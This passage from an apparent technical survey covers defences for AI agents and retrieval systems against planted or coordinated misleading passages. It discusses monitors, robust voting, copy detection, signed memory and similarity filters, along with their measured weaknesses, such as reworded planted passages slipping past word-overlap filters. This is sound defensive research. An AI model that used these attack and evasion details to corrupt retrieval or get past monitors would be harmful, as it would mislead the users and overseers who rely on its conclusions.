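Each question in these attacks is harmless on its own, so researchers tried checking each new question against the earlier ones, a method called query auditing. The software refuses to answer if the new answer, combined with the previous ones, would reveal something protected. *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) states the aim as ensuring that no sequence of queries is enough to infer protected information about an individual. An auditor would answer the first question about the department's salaries and refuse the second.

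Refusing to answer a query can itself leak information. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* shows this with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum, learns that it is 15, and then asks for the largest, which the auditor refuses to give. If the largest were 9, the auditor would have answered, because the user still wouldn't know whose number it was. The answer would reveal individual values only if the largest were 5, because all three would then have to be 5. The user therefore learns all three numbers from the refusal.

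A "simulatable" auditor avoids this leak by using only the questions and earlier answers, not the secret data, to decide whether to answer. In the example, it would refuse to give the maximum whatever the three numbers were. As a result, it also withholds answers that would have been safe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another auditing method that avoids this leak, for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other statistics.

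The other difficulty is computation. Suppose four people's records contain a 1 if they have an illness and a 0 if they don't, and a user learns three totals:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1.

The last two equations imply that x = y, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1. Since every value is 0 or 1, x and y must be 0, and w and z must be 1. The user can now work out all four secret values, though the equations would have many other solutions if the values could be any numbers. An auditor therefore has to consider what the user already knows about the data. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that auditing sums over yes-or-no data is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

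Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives both problems as reasons to look beyond auditing. Her alternative, differential privacy, adds randomness so that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, one record can raise a probability by at most about 10.5%. The guarantee is weaker for groups, and ten records together can multiply a probability by up to about 2.7.

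### A million combinations

Checking combinations of items soon becomes slow for an agent too. Twenty items form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in all, and each further item doubles the number of subsets. At one second per combination, a model would check the pairs in about three minutes and all the subsets in about 12 days.

A defender doesn't always need to check every combination. One check of the whole set is enough to tell whether any of the facts logically establish a claim, because adding facts never invalidates a deduction. That single check may still be hard, as the audit of yes-or-no data showed. The defender needs to check smaller combinations mainly to find out which items were responsible, or when an agent will later see only part of the set. For example, an agent that retrieves five of its twenty stored notes could face any of 15,504 combinations. Checking only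 the five notes it has retrieved, just before it decides, takes much less work.

### The analogy reversed

A database auditor tries to stop readers from inferring a true secret, and so should object when the evidence establishes that secret. An agent's monitor should instead object when the agent accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't establish.

This reversal makes some database defences unsuitable. Vaguer answers protect a salary by leaving several values possible, but vaguer evidence would leave an agent more gaps to fill with guesses. The database's owner also knows in advance that salaries are secret, whereas an agent's developer rarely knows which false conclusion an attacker wants the agent to reach. Both problems still require judging the items by what follows from them together.

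### Influence and support

One way to look for unsupported conclusions is to find the items that influence the agent most. Hu and colleagues tried this on the misleading feeds from their Generative Montage attack. They measured a model's belief as m(X), the log odds that it answers "true" after reading X. The "belief pull" of post pᵢ is the change it causes when the model reads it alone:

δᵢ = m({pᵢ}) − m(∅),

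where ∅ is an empty feed. If a model gives a claim a probability of 20% without any posts and 50% after reading one, that post has a pull of 1.39.

A post's pull partly predicted its effect in the complete feed. Averaged over six models, deleting the post with the highest pull lowered the log odds by 2.73 more than deleting another post at random, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by about 15. The difference varied widely between models. It was 0.08 for the smallest DeepSeek model and 7.71 for the largest Qwen model.

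The same posts had no consistent effect when moved into ordinary feeds. Average belief rose in all three Qwen models and fell in all three DeepSeek models, so a list of generally dangerous posts would help little.

The spread of the pulls within a feed, or "response dispersion", separated attack feeds from ordinary reporting with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the model's belief after reading the whole feed. This doesn't show that dispersion detects deception, because the ordinary feeds differed from the attacks in several ways, including how their posts were chosen and written.

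#### Worlds with known answers

Hu and colleagues built synthetic worlds in which they knew what each set of facts established. Each world consists of entities linked by a relation such as "happened before" or "is inside". A claim about two entities follows from the evidence if the links in the evidence form a path from one to the other. For example, if a meeting ended before a power cut and the power cut came before a theft, the meeting ended before the theft. If the evidence shows only that the power cut and the theft both came after the meeting, it doesn't establish which of them came first.

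Dispersion separated attacks from short statements of randomly chosen facts with AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00, but it barely separated them from full narratives written around such facts. It apparently reflected the form of the text, since short statements averaged 46 characters and narrated posts about 250.

The detector did worse when attacks were compared with valid evidence. Hu and colleagues generated 48 narratives whose facts established the claim and compared them with attacks in three models. The AUCs were 0.28, 0.41 and 0.51, where a value below 0.5 means the supported narratives tended to have more dispersion than the attacks. Measuring influence can direct a reviewer to the posts that matter, but the reviewer still has to decide whether those posts justify the conclusion.

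### How Grounded Monitor works

Grounded Monitor, the defence that Hu and colleagues built after these tests, examines how each post relates to a specific claim:

1. The monitor receives the feed and the claim.
2. A classifier, GPT-4.1-mini, labels each post. A post "grounds" the claim if its accuracy would make the claim necessarily true. It is "abductive" if it makes the claim plausible without establishing it. The other labels are "undermines" and "irrelevant".
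3. The monitor counts the labels and calculates the feed's salience, which measures how strongly the feed promotes the claim.
4. It sets the abductive posts aside and checks whether any grounding post remains.
5. It raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and there is no grounding post.
6. After an alarm, the agent reads a warning before it judges the claim. The feed stays unchanged, and the agent may answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false".

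If n posts include g grounding, a abductive and u undermining ones, salience is

(g + a − u) / ⌈n/2⌉,

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. The brackets mean rounding up. For a feed of seven posts the denominator is 4, so two abductive posts and no others that bear on the claim are enough for an alarm.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers all make this plausible, but none establishes it, as an official closure notice would. The classifier labels each post by what would follow if the post were accurate, so a forged notice would also count as grounding and prevent the alarm. The monitor therefore needs a separate fact-check for false items.

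It must also be given a claim to examine. In the experiment, Hu and colleagues supplied the rumour. A deployed monitor could use the agent's draft conclusions instead, but this would require one classifier call for each pair of post and claim. A report with five conclusions drawn from twenty posts would take 100 calls.

#### What the gains measure

The test used 158 rumours and 80 true claims, each with a feed composed to promote it. An agent scored a point for accepting a true claim, or for answering "false" or "uncertain" to a rumour. With the monitor, the accuracy of four small open models rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a second version, Hu and colleagues replaced the names with fictional ones and generated new feeds, so that the models were less able to rely on remembering the events. The gains in that version were 5.6 to 13.7 points.

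These gains combine the effects of the warning and the extra "uncertain" option, which was not tested without the warning. The warning also included an instruction to prefer "uncertain" to "true" when support was only abductive. The mix of claims favoured doubt as well, because an agent that never accepted a claim would have been right about all 158 rumours and scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and each scored lower on the original feeds.

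The support labels contain useful information. At least one grounding post appeared in 38.8% of the feeds for true claims, but in only 6.3% of those for rumours. An agent that accepted a claim only when the monitor found a grounding post, and always accepted it then, would have scored about 75%. But if 90% of the claims had been true, this rule would have scored about 44%, while an agent that believed every claim would have scored 90%. The monitor therefore suits situations where a feed is likely to be misleading or where accepting a false claim is much worse than missing a true one.

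### Sound conclusions that take several steps

One objection to Grounded Monitor is that good reasoning often combines facts that are insufficient alone. Concluding that a plane descended rapidly, for example, may require two altitude readings, the time of each, and confirmation that both refer to the same aircraft. The classifier by definition labels the posts containing these facts abductive, even when together they prove the claim.

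Models can do at least simple versions of this reasoning. In the synthetic worlds, three models accepted claims requiring two or more links 96.8% to 100% of the time. Grounded Monitor would have warned against these correct conclusions whenever no single post contained the whole path and the feed was salient enough.

Hu and colleagues divided the claims in their Twitter sample into statements of one fact and interpretations of several facts:

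| Type of claim | Example | True claims with a grounding post | Rumours with a grounding post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | "11 people died" | 40.3% of 72 | 6.7% of 120 |
| Interpretation | "the plane descended rapidly" | 25.0% of 8 | 5.3% of 38 |

The two rows differ in the direction the objection predicts, but the lower figure for true claims rests on only two feeds out of eight. That sample is too small to measure how badly the monitor handles interpretations. The first row is more worrying, because 43 of the 72 true claims about a single fact also had no grounding post. The feeds for true claims had an average salience of 0.889, so most of these 43 probably triggered the alarm.

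Some of those alarms may have been correct. If a feed doesn't establish a claim, "uncertain" is a reasonable answer even when the claim is true, but the scoring counts it as a mistake. The published figures don't separate true claims that the posts jointly established from those they left open, so the gains in accuracy are a poor measure of how well the monitor judges support. Hu and colleagues suggest evaluating the support labels separately from the agent's final decisions.

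They also propose an extended monitor that would identify the premises of a conclusion, link each to a post, and check the steps between them. If the agent had to write out its argument and cite a post for each premise, the monitor would only have to check the steps in that argument, rather than search a million subsets. Errors would still add up. If the monitor had an independent 95% chance of judging each step correctly, it would get all five steps of an argument right only 77% of the time.

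Even a perfect checker of this kind would not help the purchasing agent choose a supplier. No number of favourable reviews proves that A is better than B, so an agent that required proof would be uncertain about every purchase. The agent has to act on partial support, so it needs to know how much support the reviews provide. That depends largely on how many independent sources the reviews come from.

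### Copying leaves shared errors

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses one check for whether at least two sources support an answer's main claim and a later one for whether those sources are independent. Independence is harder to check because websites often copy without attribution. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs among the false reports that spread across several sources.

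*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed detecting copying between sources by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful, independent sources will often agree on the right answer but are unlikely to choose the same wrong one.

In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. The first site is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copy from the third, including three of its errors, so a majority vote gets three researchers' employers wrong. The first two sites also agree on three researchers, but only on true values, which is much weaker evidence of copying than shared errors. Discounting the copies corrects two of the three mistakes, and giving more weight to the most accurate site corrects the last.

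To turn this into a probability, suppose each source makes an independent error with probability ε, there are n possible wrong answers to each question, and a copier copies a fraction c of its values. Two sources share t true values and f false ones, and differ on d. If α is the initial probability that one copies from the other, the formula used by Dong and colleagues is equivalent to

odds of copying = α/(1 − α) × Aᵗ × Bᶠ × (1 − c)ᵈ,

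where A = 1 + cε/(1 − ε) and B = 1 − c + cn/ε. With illustrative values of ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100, each shared truth multiplies the odds by 1.2 and each shared error multiplies them by about 400. Each difference divides them by 5.

Suppose the initial probability of copying between two sites is 10%. If the sites agree on ten values, that probability rises to 41% when all ten are true and to 99.6% when one is false. One shared false value is about as strong evidence of copying as 33 shared true values.

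The method doesn't discard copies, because a copier may check some values or add its own. When one source copies directly from another, its agreement counts as 1 − c of a vote, or 0.2 here. If nine of the ten supplier reviews were copies of the first, all ten together would count as 2.8 votes. Treating these as 2.8 independent reviews would give supplier A a probability of about 44%, so the agent would stay with B.

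#### When the copied items are true

An attacker who copies or selects only true items leaves no shared errors. The defender then has to rely on A, the factor for shared truths, which gets closer to 1 as sources become more accurate. If the error rate is 2% instead of 20%, ten shared truths raise the probability of copying only from 10% to 11.6%. Reliable sources agree because they describe the same world, so their agreement is almost no evidence of copying. The accurate posts in a Generative Montage feed come from one producer, but the method would find little evidence of that.

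A shared error is also weaker evidence when the mistake is common. If only two wrong answers were plausible, a shared error would multiply the odds by about 8 instead of 400. Dong and colleagues extend their model to handle cases where some errors are more common than others.

A defender also has to know which values are false, which is often what the agent is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues address this by alternately estimating which values are true and which sources copy, using each estimate to improve the other. But if a large group of planted sources agrees on a false value, the early rounds may accept it as true. The method would then treat their agreement, the strongest sign of copying, as agreement on a true value.

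The method works best on sources that answer many of the same factual questions, such as online bookshops that list author names for thousands of books. Supplier reviews rarely overlap in this way. Ten reviewers who have each written once about the same valve may have only a favourable opinion in common, and the method can count only factual errors.

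## Make the decision robust instead of detecting the attack

Because every detector described so far raises some false alarms, another group of researchers tries to design decisions that a few items can't change, regardless of who wrote them or why. If a purchasing agent would make the same choice after losing any two of its ten reviews, it doesn't need to check whether two of them are fake.

This approach also lets a designer prove how robust the result is. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, note that many defences looked strong against known attacks until someone invented a better attack. They aim instead for a certificate, a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, even by an attacker who knows the whole defence. The limit is usually on the number of planted items.

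### A vote among separate passages

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so a single planted passage can affect how it uses the others. RobustRAG, the system that Xiang and colleagues built, separates them:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know".
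3. The system combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each group.

The vote failed in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where all five analysts read the same misleading feed. In RobustRAG, each voter reads different text, so one planted passage can corrupt only one vote.

For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the answers by counting votes. Each passage adds at most one vote to an answer, so an attacker who can plant up to k′ passages can't overturn an answer that leads by more than k′ votes among the remaining passages.

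Free text is harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer, and discard the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords would be kept under any attack within the limit and which would always be discarded. They try every combination of the keywords that an attack could affect. If the final answer is correct each time, no attack within the limit can make it wrong.

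With one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. With five in ten, they certified no answers in their short-answer test.

These figures are for a test set. Computing them requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages, and a working agent has neither. The agent can make a more limited check during a vote. If the winner leads by more than k′ votes and at most k′ passages are planted, the honest passages must have favoured the same answer. But the agent has to assume a value for k′ without being able to verify it.

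### The largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins by asking for an answer from each document alone. It discards documents that produce "I don't know", then uses a language model trained to recognise contradictions to compare every pair of remaining answers. It selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents if two sets are equally large. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full and answers again, which loses less information than working from keywords.

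If fewer than half of the documents are planted and the contradiction detector is perfect, the system selects exactly the honest documents. In this idealised case, honest documents never contradict one another and always contradict planted ones, so any set of mutually consistent documents that includes a planted one must be a minority.

The other guarantee holds even when the detector makes mistakes, but only if at most a fifth of the documents are planted. The probability of selecting no planted document then approaches 1 as the number of documents grows, if the error rates are low enough. With eight honest documents, the detector has to be wrong about fewer than roughly 6% of honest pairs. The proof also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful against an attacker, because wording that hides a contradiction with one honest answer may also hide contradictions with the others.

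A robust defence can have little effect on accuracy when there is no attack. With no defence, GPT-4o-mini answered 66.6% of Natural Questions correctly without an attack and 58.6% when the top-ranked document was false. The corresponding figures were 66.0% and 64.2% with ReliabilityRAG, and 60.4% and 58.0% with RobustRAG.

#### Whether to trust the ranking

Xiang and colleagues don't rely on search rankings because attackers can manipulate them, while Shen and colleagues argue that search engine companies have had decades of practice at resisting manipulation. The version of Shen and colleagues' method for 50 documents makes 20 draws of two documents each, favouring those ranked near the top, and compares the resulting answers. The top document is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last one. In one test, moving a planted document from first place to last reduced attack success from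 about 22% to 1%. RobustRAG did better when the planted document was in first place.

Web search rankings probably contain useful information about reliability. But an agent's memory or a small company's document store may rank items only by similarity to the question, and an attacker can easily write text that resembles the question.

### One, two and three planted passages

Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves five passages about which supplier's valve passed a pressure test. The correct answer is B, and every planted passage gives A as the answer. Each planted passage displaces the lowest-ranked genuine one.

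In the favourable case, all the honest passages yield the answer B. In the noisy case, the original five passages, in rank order, yield B, "I don't know", C, B and "I don't know".

| Planted passages | Votes in the favourable case | Votes in the noisy case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B 4, A 1 | B 2, A 1, C 1 |
| 2 | B 3, A 2 | A 2, B 1, C 1 |
| 3 | A 3, B 2 | A 3, B 1 |

In the favourable case, the certificate holds for one and two planted passages, because B leads among the honest passages by 4 votes and 3 votes respectively. With three, the attacker has a majority and wins. In the noisy case, B still wins against one planted passage but has no certificate, because its lead over C is only one vote. An attacker who knew this could plant support for C and force a tie. With two planted passages, the attacker wins outright, although three of the five are honest. Choosing the largest consistent set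 would give the same winners.

#### What Li and colleagues measured

Li and colleagues ran both defences against their coordinated passages, with five retrieved passages per question. The answers were short and either matched or didn't, so the largest consistent set was the most common answer and the two defences gave identical results. Attack success was 0.228 when one planted passage reached the top five, 0.519 with two and 0.591 with three. The attacker had a majority in 52.9% of targeted cases, so overall attack success was 0.512, only slightly below the 0.576 without a defence.

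These results don't contradict the certificates. Three planted passages out of five exceed every limit above. Two planted passages exceed the one-fifth limit, and fall under the more generous one only if the honest answers are consistent and the detector is perfect. Xiang and colleagues also state that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, and passages with no relevant information don't count as useful. Shen and colleagues found that only 31% of the documents they examined, retrieved through Google for Natural Questions, contained the answer. If the same share applied here, three honest passages would include fewer than one useful passage on average, so the noisy case is more realistic.

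We should also expect some attacks with a single planted passage to succeed, since Xiang and colleagues could certify at most 36% of Natural Questions even with one planted passage in ten. The questions for which three planted passages reached the top five may have had weaker honest evidence to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of the third passage.

The test still matters for anyone deploying these defences, because a certificate holds only up to a limit on the planted share of what the agent reads. An attacker who controls a tiny share of the collection can exceed that limit through retrieval. When Li and colleagues placed the passages in the full collection, where majorities were rarer, the defences reduced attack success from 0.513 to 0.417. CoordGuard, by contrast, is weakest against a single planted passage.

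### Adding honest passages

If certificates fail because honest evidence is scarce, a developer can add more of it. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by enlarging a collection with texts containing the correct answers. The success rate of one attack on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion and to 3% with a large one. A stronger attack still succeeded 20% of the time after the large expansion. Retrieving more passages from the original collection didn't help much, so the number of correct texts matters more than the total number. This remedy suits well-documented facts, but it can't provide independent evidence about a small supplier that only ten people have reviewed.

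*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It embeds each combination and looks for the smallest region centred on one combination that contains more than half of them. The model then receives a weighted average of the embeddings of the three passages in the central combination. This avoids generating a separate answer from every passage, and took about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

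The method's guarantee requires most combinations to contain no planted passage. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 combinations are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though six of the eight passages are legitimate.

The certificate also covers less than RobustRAG's. It limits how far the selected embedding can move, but doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under one attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two embeddings that far apart have a cosine similarity of only 0.33, so their texts could be very different. The defence performed much better in tests than this limit suggests. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time, against 9% for RobustRAG and 46% without a defence. Accuracy on clean questions was 60%, compared with 67% for RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues therefore have good evidence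 that their defence works against the attacks they tested, but only a weak guarantee against others.

### Votes and cheap identities

All these methods assume the attacker can supply only a few of the items. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines the same assumption in peer-to-peer networks, where computers owned by different people store copies of data or check one another's work. Such a network can tolerate some dishonest computers if the rest outnumber them. But if one computer can pose as many, its owner can control a large share of the network. Douceur showed that without a central authority, posing as many computers is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

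Retrieved passages have the same problem. An attacker needs three planted passages to outvote two useful honest ones, and publishing a third web page costs very little. Counting votes more carefully doesn't help if they may all come from the same person. The defender has to make identities hard to create or count something that the attacker can't easily multiply.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but the certifying authority has to ensure that each person or organisation receives exactly one identity. A company can come close to this for its own employees. Nobody does it for the web, where people can legally own ten sites and often have innocent reasons to.

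#### Limits per source

A less demanding measure is to cap the number of items from each source, using whatever provenance (the record of where an item came from and how it reached the agent) is available. If each source may supply at most c items and the attacker controls a sources, the attacker can plant at most a × c items. A defence that tolerates three planted items can tolerate three dishonest sources if the cap is one, but only one dishonest source if the cap is two.

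In the favourable five-passage case, three planted passages from a single site would win without a cap. If the cap allowed only one passage per site and honest passages replaced the two removed, B would win by four votes to one. If the attacker spreads the planted passages over three sites, the cap changes nothing unless the defender knows that the sites have the same owner.

The source cap also needs to apply to passages that replace removed ones. Li and colleagues kept one passage from each suspicious cluster and refilled the empty places from the ranking. This brought planted passages back, and attack success was between 0.45 and 0.49. They grouped passages by similarity instead of by owner, so this isn't a direct test of source caps, but refilling would cause the same problem.

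Caps also remove honest evidence. A manufacturer's website may contain the only reliable specifications for a valve, spread over several pages. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read every page but count the site as one source when it judges how widely a claim is supported.

### Signed memory

Provenance is easier to enforce in an agent's own memory, because the developer controls the software that writes to it. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each memory entry. A server with a secret key calculates the signature from the entry's text, session and time, and the agent ignores any entry whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who gains access to the database without the key can add text but can't produce a valid signature. In tests on 15 business scenarios, this reduced the success rate of attacks that used unsigned entries from 93–100% to zero.

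A signature shows that an entry came through the approved route, but the entry can still be false. If a supplier's salesperson persuades the agent to remember a false claim, the server will sign that claim too.

Sharma therefore adds random sampling. The agent retrieves 20 signed memories, draws five at random and answers from them, and does this five times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. With t planted entries among the 20, the probability that one draw is clean is

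p = C(20 − t, 5) / C(20, 5),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The certificate assumes the worst, that any draw with a planted entry gives a malicious answer, and calculates the probability that this happens in at least three draws out of five:

| Planted entries among 20 | Probability that a draw is clean | Upper limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10.4% |
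| 2 | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 68% |

With one planted entry, the measured rate was 8.0%. The limit rises quickly with more planted entries, and for the fifteen slanted notes about supplier A it would be nearly 100%. A small memory is also harder to protect. With 10 honest entries and one planted entry, attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time.

#### How answers are counted

Counting votes by exact wording would favour the attacker. Suppose three draws give the correct answer in three different phrasings, and two repeat the same planted sentence. The planted sentence wins with two votes, because each correct phrasing gets only one. Sharma calls this the "Consistent Minority Effect" and avoids it by having the judge label the meaning of each answer.

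But a judge that can recognise the correct answer is a strong assumption, since an agent with one would hardly need the vote. A working system could instead group answers that agree in meaning, as ReliabilityRAG does, without deciding which group is right.

Sharma also claims to prove that no filter can guarantee safety by checking only the content of memories. The argument shows that an attacker can write fluent, relevant text that passes a similarity threshold, but it doesn't rule out a filter that can detect false claims. It therefore supports using provenance but doesn't show that content checks are useless.

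### Confirmation through another channel

When an action is costly or hard to reverse, the agent can require evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control. Before placing a large order, for example, the purchasing agent could look up supplier A's certification in the regulator's register, or ask the company's engineers to test a sample. An attacker who can plant any number of reviews would still have to tamper with the register or the sample.

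The agent has to choose the channel independently of the evidence it is checking. If it calls a number from a planted web page, the attacker will answer. Two news sites that both rely on the supplier's press release also count as a single channel, even if they have different owners.

Such checks take time, so they make most sense for decisions where a mistake is expensive. Suppose a check costs $20 and catches nearly every manipulated purchase, and one purchase in a hundred is manipulated. The check is worthwhile when a bad purchase would cost more than about $2,000. The developer won't know the actual rate of manipulation, but for a $50,000 order the check would be worthwhile even if the rate were one in 2,000.

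### What a majority leaves out

Limiting the influence of a few items also limits the influence of a few honest ones. If four passages praise a valve and the fifth reports that the manufacturer recalled it yesterday, the fifth may be the only one that matters. With its settings for short answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it appears in two of ten answers, and for biographies it requires four, so it drops a correct detail that only one source mentions. This probably explains part of why the quality of Llama 2's biographies fell from 71.8 to 62.2 on a 100-point scale with keyword aggregation.

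The loss of accuracy varies widely between tests. ReliabilityRAG lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than one point with ten documents. In Li and colleagues' version, with five passages and a smaller model, accuracy on clean questions fell from 0.328 to 0.216, or about a third fewer correct answers. Their version also simplified both defences to a plurality vote, so it may overstate how much accuracy the full systems lose.

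Separating passages causes another problem when the answer depends on combining them. Separation should weaken instructions split across passages and some misleading selections of true facts, because the model never reads all the parts together, though none of these studies tested this. But it also prevents the model from combining two honest articles, which HotpotQA questions require. RobustRAG gave no protection on HotpotQA in Li and colleagues' test, where the attack success rate was 0.751 with it and 0.735 without it. An honest article may contain only half of the answer, while each planted passage states a complete false answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking these multi-part questions into simpler ones and voting on each.

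A vote is the wrong rule for warnings such as a recall. The agent could treat even one credible report as a reason to check the regulator's register before buying. An attacker could then delay a purchase by publishing a false recall notice, but the agent would find no such recall in the register, and a short delay usually does less harm than a defective valve.

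## Can manipulation be told from honest agreement?

Honest sources that describe the same fact tend to resemble one another, and so do the texts in a manipulation campaign. Li and colleagues call the resemblance among honest sources "benign co-relevance", and it caused most of CoordGuard's serious mistakes. The four views of defence first differ on how to handle this problem. Searching for coordination works only if planted agreement differs measurably from honest agreement, while a robust vote treats both the same way.

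### Six reworded passages per question

Lee and Kim found that near-identical planted passages rarely produced the attacker's answer, but they built their benchmark mainly to study what they call polymorphic Sybils, passages that support the same false answer in different words. For each question, a small language model wrote six of these, each about 100 words long.

Lee and Kim measured how much two passages overlap by dividing the number of distinct words found in both by the number found in either. Two passages with 60 distinct words each, 29 of them shared, would score 29/91, or 0.32, the benchmark's average. No pair scored above 0.60. A larger model then rejected any group in which three or more passages supported only the correct answer. This left 2,982 groups from 3,145 questions.

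Five models answered the questions from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, with and without the attack. Lee and Kim added the planted passages just before the final ranking, and about four of the six usually reached the top ten. They sorted every output into one of four types:

| Reader | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacked | Attacker's answer | No answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
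| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% | 34.9% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4% | 32.0% | 15.8% | 23.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 27.3% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 36.7% | 27.4% |

Lee and Kim stress that attack success rate does not count the outputs in the last two columns, which make up about half or more of the total. But those outputs were even more common before the attack (52.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, against 47.4% during it), so most of them are ordinary failures.

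The damage is clearer in a harsher test, where each question came with six planted passages, two passages that supported the correct answer, and two filler passages. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered only 30.4% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. It gave the attacker's answer to 26.2%, declined to answer 31.4%, and gave another wrong answer to the rest.

Lee and Kim used the same arrangement to compare reworded passages with near-copies on 500 questions. Rewording raised the share of responses that gave the attacker's answer from 4.0% to 22.8%. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the reworded passages (19.2% against 16.4%), because the additional attacker's answers replaced refusals and random errors. The test covered only Qwen2.5-72B and one mix of passages, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

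#### What the filters caught

Rewording also helped the passages get past filters:

| Filter | Near-copy groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

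The zero in the first row is largely a result of Lee and Kim's decision to keep word overlap low in the benchmark. The embedding filter does better because the passages still share a meaning. Catching 85.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.8% looks like a good compromise.

However, the detection rates are for whole groups, while the false-positive rates are for pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Six passages form 15 pairs. If one similar pair is enough to flag a group, and honest pairs pass the threshold independently, a false-positive rate of 1.8% per pair becomes 24% per group, and 12.1% becomes 86%. Real pairs aren't independent, so the true group rates are probably lower, but they could still be far above 1.8%. CoordGuard's developers did score whole sets of five passages. The AUC was at most 0.740 in their comparison of seven embedding models, though it reached 0.80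 in a test limited to attacks with at least two planted passages among the five.

The planted passages may also be unusually easy to detect. One model produced each group by paraphrasing a shared template, which would make the passages more alike in meaning than texts by six different writers.

### One real alert in two hundred

When attacks are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can make most alerts false. In one setting, Li and colleagues calibrated CoordGuard's gate on 500 honest queries, and it then intervened on 51% of attacked queries and 10% of honest ones. If one query in 1,000 were attacked, then out of 100,000 queries the gate would flag 51 of the 100 attacked ones and about 9,990 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about one alert in 200 would be real.

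An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 5.1, but those odds start at 1 to 999. The odds rise even less when the planted passages have to compete in the full collection. In that test, a gate that intervened on 10% of honest queries caught only 28% of attacked ones, so at the same starting odds about one alert in 360 would be real.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. If the agent deletes the suspicious passages, every false alarm can make it miss a correct answer. At this setting, accuracy on honest queries fell from 0.328 to 0.308, and attack success fell from 0.576 to 0.325. Over the same 100,000 queries, the agent would lose about 2,000 correct answers to prevent about 25 successful attacks.

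The agent could instead keep the passages and run a second check. Suppose this check confirms 90% of real attacks and 2% of false alarms. Of the 10,041 alerts, about 46 real ones and 200 false ones would remain, so nearly one in five of the remaining alerts would be real. If the agent deleted passages only in these cases, it would lose about 40 correct answers instead of 2,000 and still prevent about 23 attacks. At one cent each, the checks would cost about $100 in total, or a little over $2 for each attack confirmed.

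| Share of queries attacked | Alerts that are real | Alerts that are real after the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 2% |

The arithmetic holds only if the two checks make independent mistakes. A second check that also measured how similar the passages are would probably repeat the first one's false alarms. The second check also can't catch the 49 attacks that the gate missed, so a developer whose second check takes little compute should lower the gate's threshold and accept more alerts. The first stage is fast enough for this, since Li and colleagues' audit takes about 33 milliseconds per query, less than a tenth of the time the model needs to write its answer.

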